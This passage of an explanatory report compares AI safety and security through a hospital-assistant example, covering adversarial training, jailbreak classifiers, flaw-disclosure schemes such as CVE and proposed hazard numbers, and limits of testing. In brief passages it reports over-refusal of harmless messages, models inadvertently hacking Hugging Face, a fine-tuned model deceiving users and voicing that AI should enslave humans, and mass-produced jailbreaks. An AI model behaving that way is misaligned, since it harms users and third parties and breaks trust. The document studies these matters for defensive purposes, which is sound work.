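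The argument does not apply to accidents. When the assistant read "the 3rd" as "the 30th", no attacker was involved. Perfect security would have guaranteed only that nobody had tampered with the model's weights, and the assistant would still have misread the date. A system can also be safe enough with very little security if nobody has a reason to attack it. The PhaseNet earthquake detectors have no protection against tampering, but a seismologist who runs them offline on old recordings faces little risk.

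Safeguards that attackers have already beaten, such as alignment training, can still prevent accidents. Qi and colleagues cite work by Hendrycks and Dietterich on image classifiers, in which a defence that attackers could bypass still made the classifier substantially more robust to common, accidental distortions. Suppose the hospital's assistant drafts 200 dangerous replies a day by mistake, and a filter catches 90% of them. If someone publishes a trick for evading the filter, the filter will still catch 180 accidental errors a day in replies to patients who have never heard of the trick. The hospital should therefore keep the filter but not rely on it to stop attackers.

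Security can also depend on safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July 2026, models from OpenAI inadvertently hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. The incident was a safety failure for OpenAI, whose models did unintended harm, and a security breach for Hugging Face. A threat model that listed only human attackers would not have covered it.

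### Whether a safe model is likely to be secure

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat also argue the converse, that a safe and responsible model is likely to have "some semblance of security". They reason that the practices which make a model safe, such as checking its output, also help to secure it, and that developers who care about safety are intent on "doing the right thing".

This claim is more about developers than about models. Conscientious people probably do tend to look after both safety and security, but safety doesn't produce security, and conscientiousness is no substitute for expertise. Sidhpurwala and colleagues say that the two properties need different skills, and that security specialists have historically lacked the skills needed for safety. They give no reason to think that safety specialists are better equipped for security.

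The available evidence mostly suggests that work on safety does not by itself make a system secure. Medical-device makers followed safety rules but still neglected cybersecurity, and language models remained open to jailbreaks after extensive safety training. Safety engineers in a 2018 survey had no clear consensus on whether security depends on safety.

Red Hat's claim has to be true if a hospital defines the conditions for safety to include attacks, because a system that is safe under those conditions must withstand any attack that would cause unacceptable harm. To establish safety, the hospital must then attack the assistant as well as watch it answer ordinary patients. If safety means only good behaviour in ordinary use, Red Hat's claim becomes a modest guess about developers' habits. Under either definition, a hospital needs more than "some semblance of security" to protect its patients'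 records.

### Experiments on trade-offs

The longest-running experimental evidence of conflict comes from image recognition. In adversarial training, developers slightly alter each training picture to fool the network, then train it to classify the altered picture correctly. In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT reported results on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. A normally trained network classified 95.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 3.5% when an attacker could alter them. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to 87.3%, nearly tripling the rate of ordinary mistakes.

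Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues then proved that such a trade-off can be unavoidable. In their artificial example, one feature of the input is hard for an attacker to change and matches the right answer with probability *p*. Many other features are each only slightly informative, but together they give the answer almost perfectly, and an attacker can shift them all. If a classifier is right on a share 1 − *δ* of ordinary inputs, its accuracy under attack is at most

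*p* / (1 − *p*) · *δ*

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that gets 99% of ordinary inputs right can get no more than 19% right under attack. A classifier that used only the hard-to-change feature would get 95% right with or without an attack.

Accuracy and robustness may conflict less on real photographs. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distances between pictures of different categories in several common datasets and found them larger than the changes attackers usually make. A classifier could therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust, and the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods. Later results fit this view. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, using far more computing power and synthetic training pictures, trained a network that correctly classified about 93.7% of ordinary pictures and 73.7% under a stronger set of attacks than the one from 2018.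 The loss of ordinary accuracy was much smaller than before, though the network still failed on about a quarter of the pictures under attack.

For language models, the conflict often takes the form of refusing harmless requests. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Of 10,000 computer-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to be statistically significant in a sample of that size. Running the system took 23.7% more computing. A successor Anthropic described in January 2026 needed much less computing and refused 0.05% of production traffic.

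These percentages are small, but the hospital handles 200,000 messages a day, so an increase of 0.38 points would mean 760 more refusals a day, and a rate of 0.05% would mean 100. Whether that damages safety depends on which messages the assistant refuses. Refusing a question about parking hardly matters, but the assistant might also refuse patients who describe an overdose, because they use many of the same words as people who ask how to poison someone. An average refusal rate over all messages does not show how often this happens.

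Other training can damage several properties at once. Jan Betley and colleagues, also in 2025, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities without telling the user. When then asked eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model did not. The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

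This gives some unexpected support to Red Hat's idea of "doing the right thing", because training a model to deceive users about one thing made it behave badly in general. The class experiment suggests that the cause was the apparent deceit rather than the insecure code, since the code in that experiment was just as insecure. The researchers did not measure whether the model had also become easier to attack. A hospital that trains its model further on its own messages should at least repeat its safety tests afterwards, even if those messages are only about appointments.

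### Secrecy as a defence

Computer security specialists have argued for openness for decades, although transparency seems to conflict with security because it can show attackers how a system works. The argument is older than their field. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy steals the system. Claude Shannon later put it more briefly: "The enemy knows the system being used." Only the key, which the users can change, should have to remain secret.

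Hall and colleagues concede that attackers may need longer to find a weakness in a system whose design is secret than in an equally well-built system whose design is public, but they object to relying on secrecy. Hiding a weakness does not remove it, and someone may find it anyway. Owners who feel protected by secrecy have less reason to look for flaws, and outsiders who could have reported them cannot see the design. NIST therefore requires full public descriptions of the ciphers entered in its competitions, so that specialists everywhere can try to break them.

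Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who noted that open code is more secure only if people study it and the developers fix the faults promptly. They also acknowledge that much of the case for openness lies in folklore and institutional memory, with few written records. The case rests on professional judgement and many examples rather than a controlled comparison.

The case for publishing a system's design is harder to make for AI than for ciphers. A cipher's design can be public because only a small key must stay secret, and users can replace the key in minutes if a spy learns it. A neural network has nothing like a key. Hall and colleagues point out that its training data shape its behaviour, so a full account of the design would include the data, which may be private. Even releasing the weights alone can expose some of the data. Publishing the measure that a system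 optimises may also make the system less useful, because people will learn to score well on it without deserving to. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this problem in security research.

AI models also take longer to repair than ordinary software. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion, which draws on Jeff Kaufman's comparison of biosecurity and cybersecurity, that AI may be more like biosecurity because its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix. If a software company issues a patch two weeks after publishing a flaw, attackers have two weeks to exploit it against careful customers, but they have a year if developers need that long to train a weakness out of a model. A publisher also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Even if it releases a corrected version, the old copies will still work, and an attacker can practise on one at home unnoticed.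 AOL and Netflix made a similar mistake when they released supposedly anonymous records about their users. Researchers showed how to identify some of the people in them, and nobody could take the records back.

These are good reasons to be cautious about releasing weights and detailed attacks, but weaker reasons to hide that a flaw exists. A hospital that learns of a weakness in its model may be unable to repair the weights, but it can disconnect the model from the calendar the same day. It needs to know what an attacker could do and which versions are affected, but it usually does not need the exact words of the attack. Transparency means giving accurate information to the right people, so a developer can withhold those words from the public and still be transparent to the hospital. Security researchers generally favour this kind of graded disclosure, ending with some form of public disclosure.

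### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained why they were keeping a set of findings secret. They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

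Anthropic had acted differently on 28 July 2026, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The paper described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in production, which may be why the company published them. The December findings concern cryptography that people are using, and replacing it takes time. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously expected.

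Kerckhoffs's principle concerns the design of a system, so it is compatible with secrecy about an attack. The companies told the public that some current cryptography is weaker than people believed and that the post-quantum standards are not affected. That is enough for a hospital to start replacing its encryption without knowing how the attack works. But outsiders cannot check the statement that there is no immediate threat without the details of the attack. They have to trust the companies and the government, although security specialists had hoped that testing ciphers in public would make such trust unnecessary.

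The delay also meant that organisations that might have begun replacing their encryption had no reason to hurry. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been discussing their progress privately with the government since the summer, and the public warning came in December. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the National Security Agency disputes reports that it requested a pause. The fear of theft is reasonable whoever is right about the request, since restricted findings stay restricted only if the companies' own security is good.

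Whether to publish a discovery and whether to look for it are separate decisions. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries may make the same discoveries anyway. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement provides some evidence for her view. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, though they did not say whether these were the same ones, and a third laboratory could plausibly do so too. Secrecy in such a case gives people time to make repairs, but it helps only if they make them.

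### The cost of honest disclosure

Developers also have a commercial reason for secrecy. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company that documents its system's limitations hands "a roadmap of its weaknesses" to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors. A risk that the company wrote down and did not fix may do it more damage in court than one it never acknowledged. A competitor that says little avoids these disadvantages. And since nobody verifies the disclosures, the honest company gains only limited trust from them.

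The result may be what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons, after the American term for a bad used car. Suppose a good assistant is worth $100,000 a year to the hospital and a bad one $40,000, half of those on the market are good, and the hospital cannot tell them apart. It should pay no more than the average, $70,000. If a good assistant costs $80,000 a year to provide, its developer will leave the market or stop paying for the tests that made it good. Investors may be no better than hospitals at telling the difference. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger practices for responsible AI were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

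The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that buyers should treat silence as bad news. By this reasoning, the developer with the best results will publish them, the next best will publish so that buyers do not assume its results are worse, and so on until only the worst stay silent. But this works only if buyers can verify what developers publish and notice what they leave out. Outsiders can repeat few of the published AI evaluations. Most of the companies contacted in 2025 for the Foundation Model Transparency Index did not write their own reports, which suggests that they did not expect silence to harm them much.

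Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent bodies to certify AI systems by their results in real use, so that a good developer can prove its quality without relying on its own word. This would help with verification, but a pass-or-fail certificate would leave out the limitations a hospital most needs to know. The hospital can also change developers' incentives by refusing to consider any assistant without a list of known weaknesses, while letting developers supply the sensitive parts in confidence. A developer that discloses nothing then loses the contract, and an honest developer can give the hospital its list without having to show it to competitors.

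## Reporting and tracking vulnerabilities and hazards

A developer's list of known weaknesses covers only what people had found by the time the hospital chose its AI assistant. If a nurse or an outside researcher finds another a year later, somebody has to check it, fix it and warn everyone else who uses the same model. The software industry has had a system for handling vulnerabilities this way for decades, and Red Hat wants to build a similar one for AI hazards.

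### Ordinary software flaws

Suppose a researcher discovers that a badly formed file makes the hospital's calendar software reveal other people's bookings. She reports this privately to the software's maker and keeps quiet for an agreed time, often 90 days, while the company works on a fix. The company's security staff triage the report by checking whether the flaw is real, judging how serious it is and deciding how soon to deal with it.

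The flaw then gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), more than 530 organisations can issue CVE numbers. Many of them are software makers that number flaws in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, the organisation best placed to number a flaw, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to do so. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, has another organisation number it. Anyone can dispute the result. An organisation that cannot reach a clear decision should lean towards issuing a number.

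Many flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The hospital's scanning software compares the catalogue with the programs on the hospital's computers and uses the scores to suggest which flaws to fix first. Meanwhile, the calendar's maker releases a fix and an advisory listing the versions that need it.

The calendar probably contains many components that other people wrote, and a flaw in one of them may not affect the calendar itself. The supplier can report this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, a machine-readable notice that lists a product as affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation. If a component mishandles image files but the calendar never opens images, the supplier can declare the calendar unaffected, and the hospital does not have to interrupt bookings to install a patch.

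### Why AI fits the system badly

A single malformed file is enough to prove the flaw in the calendar, and anyone with the same version can repeat the test. But if the hospital's assistant gives a wrong dose once, that shows only that it sometimes makes mistakes, which was already known. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use to its maker, and even thousands of missed emails may require only an update to the training data. A reliable method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. At the other extreme, some outputs are unacceptable even once. Whoever triages a report has to decide where it falls between these extremes.

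Repairs are also harder to define and check. A developer may have to retrain the model or change its declared purpose, and customers who use the model online often cannot see which version they are using. After an update, people outside the company may be unable to reproduce the problem.

Many harms do not involve a security breach. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. The incidents harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, but there was no attacker. The CVE rules advise against treating behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, so these errors would not normally get a CVE number.

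Attacks on models are a harder case. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers are for discrete weaknesses that somebody can fix, and that most attacks on AI exploit either the normal behaviour of machine learning or the design of the surrounding application. It concludes that the application should get the number, rather than the model. The CVE rules only partly support this position. They forbid organisations from deciding whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, and they mention AI by name. But under the same rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique is not usually a vulnerability, which would seem to exclude many jailbreaks that get past a filter.

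Earlier decisions about which AI flaws receive CVE numbers were inconsistent. Cattell and colleagues report that a method of copying Proofpoint's email filter, which could help an attacker evade it, received one. A method of fooling Cylance's malware detector received only a notice from CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities. NVIDIA is right that a hospital can do little with a general warning that models are open to attack. But if a particular version of a model obeys instructions written in a certain style, the hospital would want to know, even before there is a fix.

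### Red Hat's proposal

In 2024, Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat proposed keeping the CVE system for vulnerabilities in AI and building a parallel one for hazards. They drew heavily on Cattell and colleagues, who had already suggested most of its parts and had written the definition that Red Hat uses for a hazard, though they called it a flaw. The system has five parts:

- **Intent and scope.** The model card states who should use the model, for what and how, and it lists known problems that the publisher is unable or unwilling to fix.
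- **A number.** Each confirmed hazard gets a "common flaws and exposures" (CFE) number, the counterpart of a CVE number.
- **A committee.** A central, neutral body assigns the numbers and keeps the records.
- **A panel.** If the publisher rejects a report, the person who made it can take the dispute to an "adjunct panel".
- **HEX statements.** The Hazards Exposure eXchange format, modelled on VEX, tells users whether a hazard affects their particular use of the model.

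The statement of intent has to be precise enough for someone to show that the model falls short of it. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose maker promises, for every customer with over 100 devices, to flag no more than one harmless file in 1,000 and miss no more than one malicious file in ten. A customer can count the errors and compare them with those limits. In one of their examples of scope, a language model comes without protections, so prompt injection is out of scope. They intended scope to exclude problems that the developer would not fix in the next year, but Red Hat's version has no time limit.

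As of 2025, no central committee existed to number AI hazards, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed that the organisations that build AI systems number them in the interim. An identifier such as ASH-2025-0023 gives the type of problem (AI Safety Hazard), the year of discovery and a running number. It goes into a Hazard-Aware System Card, which extends an ordinary system card with a list of the hazards that the builders found before release, their probabilities and the safeguards against them. The card also records which flaws each new version fixes.

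The paper follows a fictional health chatbot that gives dangerous advice when users frame their questions around celebrities' wellness habits. Its builder notices a rise in complaints, assigns the problem the number ASH-2025-0142, makes a filter more sensitive to celebrity names, changes the chatbot's instructions and publishes a new card. The builder carries out every step itself, and the card's link to the full incident report works only inside the company.

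Sidhpurwala and colleagues call this arrangement "not an ideal solution". They expect it to cause confusion, overlapping identifiers and misinformation about what a hazard affects and how to fix it, but they think it is better than having no identifiers.

### One hazard from report to public record

Suppose that, according to its model card, the hospital's model will mark at least 99% of messages describing a possible heart attack as urgent, however patients word them. A nurse notices that the assistant has offered routine appointments to several people who wrote about "tightness" or "pressure" without mentioning pain. She searches the hospital's complaints and finds 60 messages describing possible heart attacks. The model marked 12 of them, or 20%, as routine.

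The hospital removes the patients' names and sends the publisher the messages, the model's answers, the version number and the promise from the card. Under the procedure that Cattell and colleagues set out, the publisher first checks that the examples show what the report claims, and finds that they do. It then checks whether the report is within scope and contradicts the declared intent. It accepts that the use is within scope but rejects the report on statistical grounds. The nurse took her examples from complaints, where failures are bound to be more common, and the model missed only 0.9% of such messages in the publisher's own tests.

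The hospital appeals. The panel examines the publisher's test data, which the publisher considers too sensitive to show the hospital. It also asks doctors to go through a random selection of the hospital's messages until they have found 1,000 that describe a possible heart attack. The results are as follows:

| Messages describing a possible heart attack | Number | Marked as routine | Share missed |
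|---|---|---|---|
| Mention pain | 950 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Do not mention pain | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| All | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |

The publisher was right about the average, and the nurse's 20% was far too high an estimate for all patients. But she was right that the model fails with a certain kind of message. With a sample of only fifty messages, the true failure rate for that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%, but even 8% is eight times the card's limit. The panel accepts the report because that limit applies to any wording.

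The committee issues a CFE number and enters the hazard in a public database, replacing the patients' messages with invented ones. The publisher issues an advisory and a HEX statement. The statement lists urgent-message sorting as affected, a clinic where nurses read every message first as protected by a safeguard, and a company that uses the model to write advertisements as unaffected. The publisher retrains the model and keeps the examples because, as Cattell and colleagues point out, a problem fixed in one version can return in a later one. The hospital does not have to wait for these steps and can start sending messages that contain "tightness" or "pressure" straight to staff on the day of the nurse's discovery.

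### A trial in Las Vegas

A similar procedure was tried in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. McGregor and colleagues write that participants submitted 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400. To earn money, they had to show that the model's behaviour contradicted its model card.

The judges returned most reports at the first stage, most often because the participant had shown a single example of a known type of failure and no evidence of a systematic one. To keep people engaged, the judges began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for systematic failures. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to demonstrate systematic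 failures and left with $2,350.

The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could submit only the failures and hide the successes. This is a good defence against disputes like the one between the nurse and the publisher, but it works only if the system used for testing keeps such records. The trial also supported Red Hat's emphasis on systems. While handling reports, the judges found that OLMo's safety filter had a more permissive setting than they expected. When it detected a harmful request, it instructed the model to refuse but did not guarantee a refusal.

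The trial provided little evidence about neutral panels. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to settle disputes, but the judges came from OLMo's own safety programme, with volunteers to help participants make their case. The judges were also available to explain what a good report looked like. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have succeeded without this help, which a nurse filling in a web form would not get.

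### The developer's control over scope

Because Red Hat's definition of a hazard depends on what the developer declared, a developer can edit the model card so that a behavior no longer counts as a hazard. If the card excludes a use, Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect the developer to close a report about it "as invalid". At DEF CON, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and that its card could be read as supporting this use. The judges changed the card to rule out legal advice, but the model continued to answer as before.

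McGregor and colleagues argue that the change makes such harm much less likely among responsible users. They don't test this, and a lawyer who fails to check whether a case exists may well not have read the model card. Exclusions are still useful, because no model suits every use and a hospital needs to know before downloading one that it isn't meant for medical messages. But if a report is closed because of an exclusion, other users never learn what the model does. HEX could prevent this, because its permitted reasons for a hazard's status include that the developer did not approve the use. The committee could publish the hazard with that label, but under Red Hat's workflow the report would probably never get that far.

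Cattell and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. Their "common use" clause brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the developer intended. Their panel could also recommend publishing a serious problem that remained out of scope. Red Hat's proposal omits the common use clause, which would help with popular uses such as medical questions. But Cattell and colleagues do not say how many users are enough, and the publisher of a downloadable model cannot easily count them. McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers could also list the uses they support and treat all others as unsupported. This would be clearer for buyers but would exclude even more reports.

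The panel may also have to reject reports of harm that occurs within the intended use. If the publisher had promised in the card only that the model would catch 99% of all heart-attack messages, it would have kept its promise, and the panel would have had to reject the nurse's report even though the model missed about one in six patients who did not mention pain. If a publisher states in the card that one dose in 1,000 will be wrong, a wrong dose is no longer unexpected. A developer that makes vague or modest promises therefore receives fewer valid reports than one that makes precise and ambitious ones. The organisers at DEF CON deliberately made unachievable claims for OLMo so that there would be plenty to report, but few companies would do this.

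A broader definition would solve much of this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as anything that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The CVE definition of a vulnerability has similar wording. The hospital could then argue that any tool for sorting patients' messages carries an implicit rule against making one group of heart patients wait, whatever average the card states. People would argue more about what was implicit, but a panel could consider the harm as well as whether the publisher had kept its word. The hospital can also protect itself by buying a model whose declared intent covers its patients and the ways they write.

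### Numbers, money and too many reports

ASH identifiers do not include the name of the organisation that issued them, so two builders could both publish an ASH-2026-0001 for unrelated hazards. Adding the issuer's name would solve this. One hazard could also get several numbers, since the model's publisher, the hospital and a second hospital might each number the heart-attack problem separately. The CVE rules address similar duplication by requiring products that are vulnerable through the same shared code to share one number. Systems that use the same weights could likewise share a hazard number, while different models with the same failing would get separate, cross-referenced numbers.

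A better format would not help if a builder declined to issue a number. Under the CVE system, another organisation can issue it after 72 hours, but the ASH arrangement has no fallback. A central committee could provide one if it had funding. Red Hat describes the CVE system's governing body as neutral and unaffiliated with government. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that the programme's only sponsor is CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the programme is still recovering from a crisis in early 2025 that made some experts doubt its future.

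A hazard committee with a single sponsor would be at least as exposed, since it would have to rule on issues such as bias and political speech. Funding from several governments and companies would reduce the risk, though developers who paid for the committee might expect lenient treatment. Cattell and colleagues think the panel, at least, could be cheap to run. They expect reporters and developers to settle most cases themselves, and suggest that the expert groups already planned for AI audits could also hear disputes.

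The number of reports may be a bigger problem than expected. People now use AI to search software for vulnerabilities, and many of the resulting reports are wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on filtering out such errors, describes the effect on programmes that pay for reports. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its payments after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports that identified confirmed flaws below 5%, and the company HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty in March 2026. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, some participants described receiving ten times as many reports as before, with many duplicates and false alarms. They also found AI useful for reproducing flaws and drafting records, but most teams still had more work than they could handle. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage*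 (2026) reports that NIST, a US government agency, stopped trying to analyse every entry in the database on 15 April, after submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025.

Hazard reports would probably be even easier to mass-produce, because anyone can ask a chatbot questions until it makes a mistake. Developers could run the submitted examples automatically before a person reads the report. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a serious flaw, but a single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. McGregor and colleagues also recommend giving priority to reporters with a good record. That would save time, but could put a nurse with one important report behind professional bounty hunters. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of 9,942 reports on HackerOne, found signs that a reporter's reputation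 may already influence which reports reviewers accept.

### What exists in late 2026

The CVE system now routinely handles vulnerabilities in AI products. OpenAI (2025) issues CVE numbers for technical security flaws that outsiders find in its products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a trial role designed for leading AI companies whose models find flaws in other people's software, but the role does not cover hazards in the models themselves.

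People who want to report a hazard can choose from many reporting systems but get little guidance. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Some researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. They conclude that reporting for AI is decades behind reporting for software.

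Longpre and colleagues' own system, FLARE-AI, accepts vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents on one form with six compulsory questions. Early questions cover whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and the answers determine which questions follow. The reporter can then send the same machine-readable report to several developers, agencies and databases. The hospital's nurse could use it without first deciding whether she had found a safety or a security problem. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They list CVE and the AI Vulnerability Database among the systems its reports are designed to fit, but they don't list either of Red Hat's identifiers, which suggests that those identifiers have not become standard.

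Public databases assign numbers to AI incidents, events in which something has already gone wrong. The invented court cases are incidents 541 and 623 in the AI Incident Database, which Cattell and colleagues describe as a collection of news stories. The database can show a hospital how similar systems have failed elsewhere, but it will miss failures that no journalist heard about. Cattell and colleagues also note that such databases give developers no formal way to reply.

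Some reporting is compulsory. The US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of medical devices to have a process for receiving reports of vulnerabilities, and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems. The first duty concerns security, and the second applies only after something has gone wrong. If the nurse notices the pattern in the heart-attack messages before it harms anyone, her discovery may fall outside both, and other hospitals that use the model will hear about it only if she, her employer or the publisher decides to tell them.

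## What a limited number of tests can prove

Before the hospital installed its AI assistant, the assistant answered 3,000 test messages without giving a dangerous reply. The test could easily have missed the problem with heart-attack messages that a nurse later found. If one message in 1,000 describes a possible heart attack, the test included about three. The problem affects only about 0.8% of such messages, so the test had only about a 2% chance of revealing it.

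A clean test still puts an upper limit on how often the assistant fails, provided the test messages resemble the ones patients really send.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant gives a dangerous reply to a message, and suppose that a failure on one message makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely. The probability of *n* messages in a row without a dangerous reply is then

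(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* were 1%, a clean run of 3,000 would be almost impossible, so the hospital can rule that rate out. Lower rates are harder to exclude. The usual convention is to reject any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

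*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 200,000 messages a day, that could mean up to 200 dangerous replies a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests are too few to establish that.

The "95% confidence" that goes with this limit means that an assistant with a true failure rate above 0.1% would have failed at least one of the 3,000 tests at least 95% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.1%.

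| Failure rate to rule out | Dangerous replies a day at that rate | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every five days | 3 million | 4.7 million |

If the hospital insists on no more than one dangerous reply in 100,000, it needs 100 times as many clean tests as it ran. For one in a million, it needs three million clean tests, which equals the number of messages it receives in 15 days. Computers could produce the replies quickly, but somebody has to judge them. A doctor who spent a minute on each of the three million replies would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work.

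### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

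They then consider what an engineer can conclude from watching software run without a failure. If the engineer starts with no opinion about its reliability, and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will last another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. For an even chance that the software will run without failure for the next billion hours, the engineer must already have watched it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a hospital with no prior opinion of its assistant should expect an even chance of a dangerous reply in the next 3,000 messages, which arrive in about 22 minutes, and a 98.5% chance within a day.

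Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

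Repairing the faults that tests find doesn't remove the limits of testing, because the common faults tend to appear first and the rest are rare. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures grew by a factor of 3.6 while its total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If the hospital changes the assistant's instructions after a failed test, it cannot simply add the earlier successes to its count, because they came from a different system.

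Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives only one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could establish even extreme reliability in 16 days. The hospital's assistant receives messages more often than that, but a rate of one failure in a million messages is much easier to establish than one in a billion hours, and the hospital can run many copies of the assistant at once.

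Judging the answers is the harder part of testing. Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By then cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, and they thought doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging results had become more important. Suppose the hospital uses software to grade three million replies, and the software misses half of the dangerous ones at random. If it flags none, the upper limit on the failure rate is two in a million instead of one. If it always misses some kind of dangerous reply, even a billion tests won't reveal that kind.

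The 2011 article also explains that the limit on what anyone can establish about software depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. This corrects a common misreading, in which other writers credited its authors with a fixed numerical limit that they had never proposed.

### Evidence besides testing

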